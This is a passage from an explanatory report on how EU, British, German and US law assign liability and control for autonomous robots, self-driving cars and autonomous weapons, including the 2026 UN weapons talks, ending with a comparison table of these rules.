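| Injury | She proves it | She proves it |
| Defect | She proves it | She proves it, or the court presumes it because the manufacturer withheld evidence, the robot broke a relevant safety rule or it obviously malfunctioned |
| Causal link | She proves it | She proves it, or the court presumes it because the injury is typical of the defect |
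| Either one, if proof is excessively difficult | No special rule | The court presumes it if she shows that it is likely |

If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence, such as the robot's risk map. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective.

She might also discover that the robot lacked devices the Machinery Regulation requires for detecting people. The court would then presume that the robot was defective. It would also presume that the defect caused the harm, because a collision is the typical result of failing to detect someone. She could win even if nobody established why the robot took that corridor.

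Her case is harder if the robot broke no specific rule and had no obvious fault, but its learned model wrongly rated the corridor as safe. She would have to show that technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The evidence may also be deleted before the patient asks for it. Under the Machinery Regulation, self-evolving machines must record data about the decisions of their software-based safety systems, but manufacturers need to keep the data for only a year. A claimant generally has three years to sue from when she knows, or should know, about the injury, the defect and who is liable. Under the regulation, the recordings also exist "exclusively" to show the authorities that the machine complies, so a manufacturer could argue that the patient has no right to them. It is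 unclear whether a court would agree.

The directive gives some protection against the moral crumple zone. A third party's mistake doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the injured person, so the manufacturer of a defective robot owes the patient full compensation even if the nurse monitoring the couriers should have noticed the danger. The manufacturer may then be able to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law. The patient's own carelessness can reduce her compensation.

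A manufacturer also can't avoid liability by showing that the fault appeared after the sale, if the cause was software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. This rule matters for robots like Waymo's, whose behaviour around school buses changed with a software release.

One defence resembles the responsibility gap. A manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. A company whose learning robot did something wholly unforeseen would probably try this defence. But the test is whether anyone could have discovered the defect, not whether the company's engineers expected it, and the defence gets harder to prove the longer the company sends updates. bidt places the possible negligence earlier, in the decision to launch a learning system without being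 able to justify why it is dependable enough.

A claim over the late antibiotics would be harder to make than one over the broken hip, because the robot didn't touch anyone. The family would have to argue that people are entitled to expect a medical courier robot not to abandon a delivery without alerting anyone. The hospital is generally not liable under the directive unless it substantially modified the robot or made it for its own use. Any claim that its staff should have noticed the missing medicine would fall under national law.

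### Who is responsible for a self-driving car

The Machinery Regulation excludes ordinary cars, and national laws determine who is responsible for driving them. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 relieves the person in the car of much of this responsibility. Under the Act, a car travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately.

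This test distinguishes supervising a car from being driven by it, much as the SAE levels do, though it doesn't use them. Waymo's remote staff, who respond only to requests, wouldn't prevent a car from meeting the definition. The Uber car in Tempe wouldn't have met it because its operator's job was to watch the road, so the Act's main protection wouldn't have covered her.

Every authorised car must have an authorised self-driving entity, a company responsible for how the car drives itself. If a feature requires someone who could take the controls, that person is the "user-in-charge". While the car is driving itself, she can't be guilty of offences that arise from how it drives, such as speeding, but she remains responsible for matters like insurance. If the car needs her to take over, it must give her a set period to do so, and she normally loses her immunity when that period ends. For cars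 that don't need a user-in-charge, a licensed operator must detect and deal with problems on the journey.

When a self-driving car breaks a traffic law, the British system deliberately regulates the company responsible for the car instead of finding an individual guilty. If the car runs a red light, the authorities can fine the company or restrict its authorisation, but nobody receives the penalty a driver would have faced. The company may still commit a crime if it hides or falsifies safety information.

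Under the earlier 2018 Act, the insurer compensates people for injuries that an insured automated car causes while driving itself, and may then recover the money from whoever was at fault. An injured pedestrian has to show that the car caused the accident, but not why its software made the choice it did. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the 2024 Act fully in the second half of 2027.

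Since 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has allowed driverless cars in approved operating areas if each car has a technical supervisor. This person, who usually works remotely, can switch off the car's driving function at any time and approve certain manoeuvres, but doesn't have to watch the car continuously.

In Germany, a driverless car must bring itself to a minimal risk condition if it could continue only by breaking traffic law, for example by crossing a solid white line to pass a delivery van blocking the lane. It then proposes a manoeuvre to the technical supervisor and sends the data needed to judge it. The supervisor can approve the manoeuvre, but the car must not carry out any instruction that would endanger people.

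The remote worker in Austin only answered a question about a bus's lights, whereas the German procedure presents the manoeuvre itself to the supervisor. She is therefore more likely to make a real decision, as long as she can tell from the data what is at stake and has time to review them.

In the courier examples, an engineer chose how to trade one risk against another. For cars, German law makes part of that choice. In an unavoidable accident, the software must give human life priority over property and animals, and it may not weigh one person's life against another's by characteristics such as age or sex.

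The car's keeper, typically the company that runs it, pays for injuries regardless of fault. The law raises the usual limit on compensation for deaths and injuries from €5 million to €10 million when a self-driving function causes the accident. The keeper must also insure the technical supervisor, who can be liable for their own mistakes.

Some reformers would go further and treat the software as a driver. bidt mentions proposals for a new legal identity, the "computer driver", which would let courts handle liability much as they do when a human drives. A court would ask whether the software had driven as carefully as a person should, a question lawyers already know how to argue. Neither Britain nor Germany has adopted this, and the injured pedestrian doesn't need it to receive compensation.

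### Weapons that select their own targets

Military rules come closest to regulating the machine's choice itself. The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

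A missile can therefore steer itself, track a moving tank and time its own detonation, and still be semi-autonomous, because a person picked the tank. A simple mine-like device that fires at whatever triggers its sensor could count as autonomous. An autonomous weapon doesn't have to set its own goal, since a commander may have ordered it to stop an armoured column and left it to choose which tank to hit.

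US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve every attack, but senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces receive them. Exempt weapons include supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases by shooting down incoming missiles.

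The people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons remain responsible for following the law of war, and a commander who orders an unlawful attack can be prosecuted. But the directive is an internal policy and gives injured civilians no right to compensation. American law also bars claims against the government arising from wartime combat. Since a 1988 Supreme Court decision, manufacturers have had a defence if they followed precise specifications that the government approved and warned it of dangers they knew about.

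A civilian injured by an autonomous weapon is therefore in a much weaker position than the patient with the broken hip. She can't expect a manufacturer or insurer to pay while others argue about blame. Holding someone accountable depends far more on finding a person who made the choice, and in several common situations people disagree about whether anyone did.

### Three disputed cases

Suppose an operator launches a drone to circle over 20 square kilometres for two hours and attack any radar of a certain model. She has selected the type of target, the area and the time, while the software finds the particular radar. One can argue that this is still a human choice, because all the radars of that model in the area form a specific group, which she selected.

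The International Committee of the Red Cross takes the opposite view. It counts a weapon as autonomous if it strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general target profile, because the user doesn't know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. The operator in this example may not know how many radars there are or whether one has moved next to a school since launch.

The same problem arose when AEGIS picked rocks on Mars, but the disagreement matters more here because there are people around a radar. The American directive is open to interpretation, but its examples of semi-autonomous weapons include homing munitions only if operators' procedures make it likely that nothing except the selected target is in the sensor's view. A weapon that searches a wide area for two hours is hard to fit into that description.

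If software proposes a target and an officer approves it, she has selected the target, so the weapon that hits it is semi-autonomous. The formal classification is the same whether she spends a day on one target using her own intelligence reports or approves targets that software proposes at a rate of 60 an hour. At that rate, she has an average of one minute for each target, so if a proper check takes ten minutes, she must rely on the software for most of them.

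Critics have some grounds to object to such a system because the directive calls for appropriate human judgement, but it sets no minimum for the time or information a person must have. Because people tend to defer to machines, a tendency called automation bias, a record of 60 approvals may be poor evidence that a person judged each case.

When a person only supervises the machine's choice, governments also disagree about what to call the system. One example is a ship's defensive gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles. A missile detected 6 kilometres away and travelling at 300 metres per second arrives in 20 seconds. A sailor can switch the gun off in that time, but can hardly verify the target first.

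Under the American directive, the ship's gun is autonomous even though the sailor can override it. China has proposed a much narrower category of unacceptable autonomous weapons, whose features include no human control throughout the process, no way to stop the weapon and an ability to learn beyond what people expected. The ship's gun has none of these features. A state can therefore support a ban on "autonomous weapons" under one definition and keep weapons that another state would call autonomous.

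British military doctrine from 2017 was even narrower in one respect, because it called a system "autonomous" only if it could understand higher-level intent. This is close to the view that an autonomous machine must do more than choose how to reach a given goal, and it excluded practically every weapon then in service. The definition was defensible, but it would be a poor boundary for a treaty whose supporters worry about weapons that choose whom to hit.

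### The UN talks and the November 2026 conference

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs. In 2023 they told a group of experts to draft elements of a possible instrument by consensus, leaving open whether it would be binding. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), the Netherlands chaired the group and developed a draft over successive sessions. A May 2025 version covered weapons that can identify or select targets, and engage them, without human intervention in those tasks.

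In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. A year later more than 70 supported it. These states generally want to ban weapons that people can't use lawfully or keep under human control, and to limit the rest, for example by restricting where and for how long a weapon may operate. Some, including Pakistan, have called for a ban for years. The Red Cross would also prohibit autonomous weapons that target people.

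Supporters of rules for autonomous weapons mainly argue that someone who uses force has to judge whether a particular attack is lawful, and can't do so without knowing what the weapon will hit. This is the practical side of what philosophers call meaningful human control. Supporters also fear that the weapons will spread before any rules exist.

The United States and Russia have argued that the existing law of war already covers autonomous weapons, and India and Israel have also resisted a new treaty. American officials have added that autonomy could spare civilians by making attacks more precise. That might prove correct for some weapons, such as those that intercept missiles over the sea. It is a reason to write careful exceptions, but a weaker reason to have no specific rules, because a precise weapon can still select the wrong targets.

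Nearly 130 countries accepted a text defining lethal autonomous weapons on 5 September 2026, as Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports, but they have not yet agreed on a treaty. Human Rights Watch complained in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the text didn't reflect all the progress the experts had made, but judged it a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty. The organisation urged states to start those negotiations at the convention's review conference in November.

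Løvold (2026) recounts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia held up the agenda on the first day and then refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. Early on Saturday 21 November, the conference settled on a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The states left open what the instrument should contain and whether it would be binding.

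*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) concludes that the participating states couldn't agree on a specific mandate for a binding agreement. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026) attributes the failure to American and Russian opposition.

The new mandate could still lead to a binding protocol, but decisions need consensus, so any state can block it again. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, called the result an "empty agreement", according to Løvold. The states that want a treaty could avoid the veto by negotiating one elsewhere, as others did for landmines in 1997. But that treaty would bind only the states that joined, and the United States and Russia would be unlikely to join.

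As of December 2026, no treaty specifically bans or regulates autonomous weapons. The general law of war applies, along with national policies such as the American directive.

### Do the rules follow the three categories?

Each set of rules singles out a different feature of the machine:

| Rule | What it treats as the machine's part | What a person must be able to do | Who pays or answers |
|---|---|---|---|
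| EU Machinery Regulation | Keeping people safe without constant help | Supervise, stop and correct the machine | The manufacturer, for compliance |
| EU AI Act | Any output of a high-risk system | Understand, override and stop it | Providers and users, through fines |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Nothing in particular | No set role | The manufacturer and some other suppliers |
| British Automated Vehicles Act | Driving without a human monitor | Take over on request, if the feature needs a user | The authorised company, with an insurer paying victims |
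| German Road Traffic Act | Driving within an approved area | Approve exceptional manoeuvres and switch the function off | The keeper, with insurance |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Selecting and engaging targets | Exercise appropriate judgement over force | Commanders and operators |

None of them matches the division between following a plan, weighing risk and deciding independently. The Machinery Regulation treats all three couriers as autonomous. The British Act would treat a shuttle on a fixed loop the same as a taxi that picks its own next destination, if both drive themselves with nobody monitoring them. None of the six adopts the ISO/IEC definition, which requires an autonomous system to be able to change its own goal or domain of use.

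A few provisions apply specifically to something like a decision. The German supervisor has to approve a manoeuvre when the vehicle cannot proceed under the ordinary traffic rules, and the American directive's requirements depend on who selects the target. Both concern a choice of means that people consider too important to be covered by a general approval of the software. This supports the view that a machine's choice can matter legally even if the machine does not set its own goal.

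Laws can sensibly assign the cost of compensation without asking whether the machine made a decision. Otherwise, an injured patient would have to win an argument that philosophers and engineers haven't settled. The company that makes a robot or puts it on the road can also insure against the cost and change the software. But an insurer can pay without anyone establishing what happened or who, if anyone, deserves blame.

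After the patient has been compensated, the three categories still help the manufacturer and the hospital work out how to divide the cost. If a fixed-route courier broke her hip, the manufacturer might argue that the hospital's technician drew a dangerous route. If the rerouting courier did it, they would argue about the risk map and who set the weight. If the task-changing courier did it, they would have to establish whether the hospital knew that the robot could leave its assigned delivery, which could determine how much each pays.
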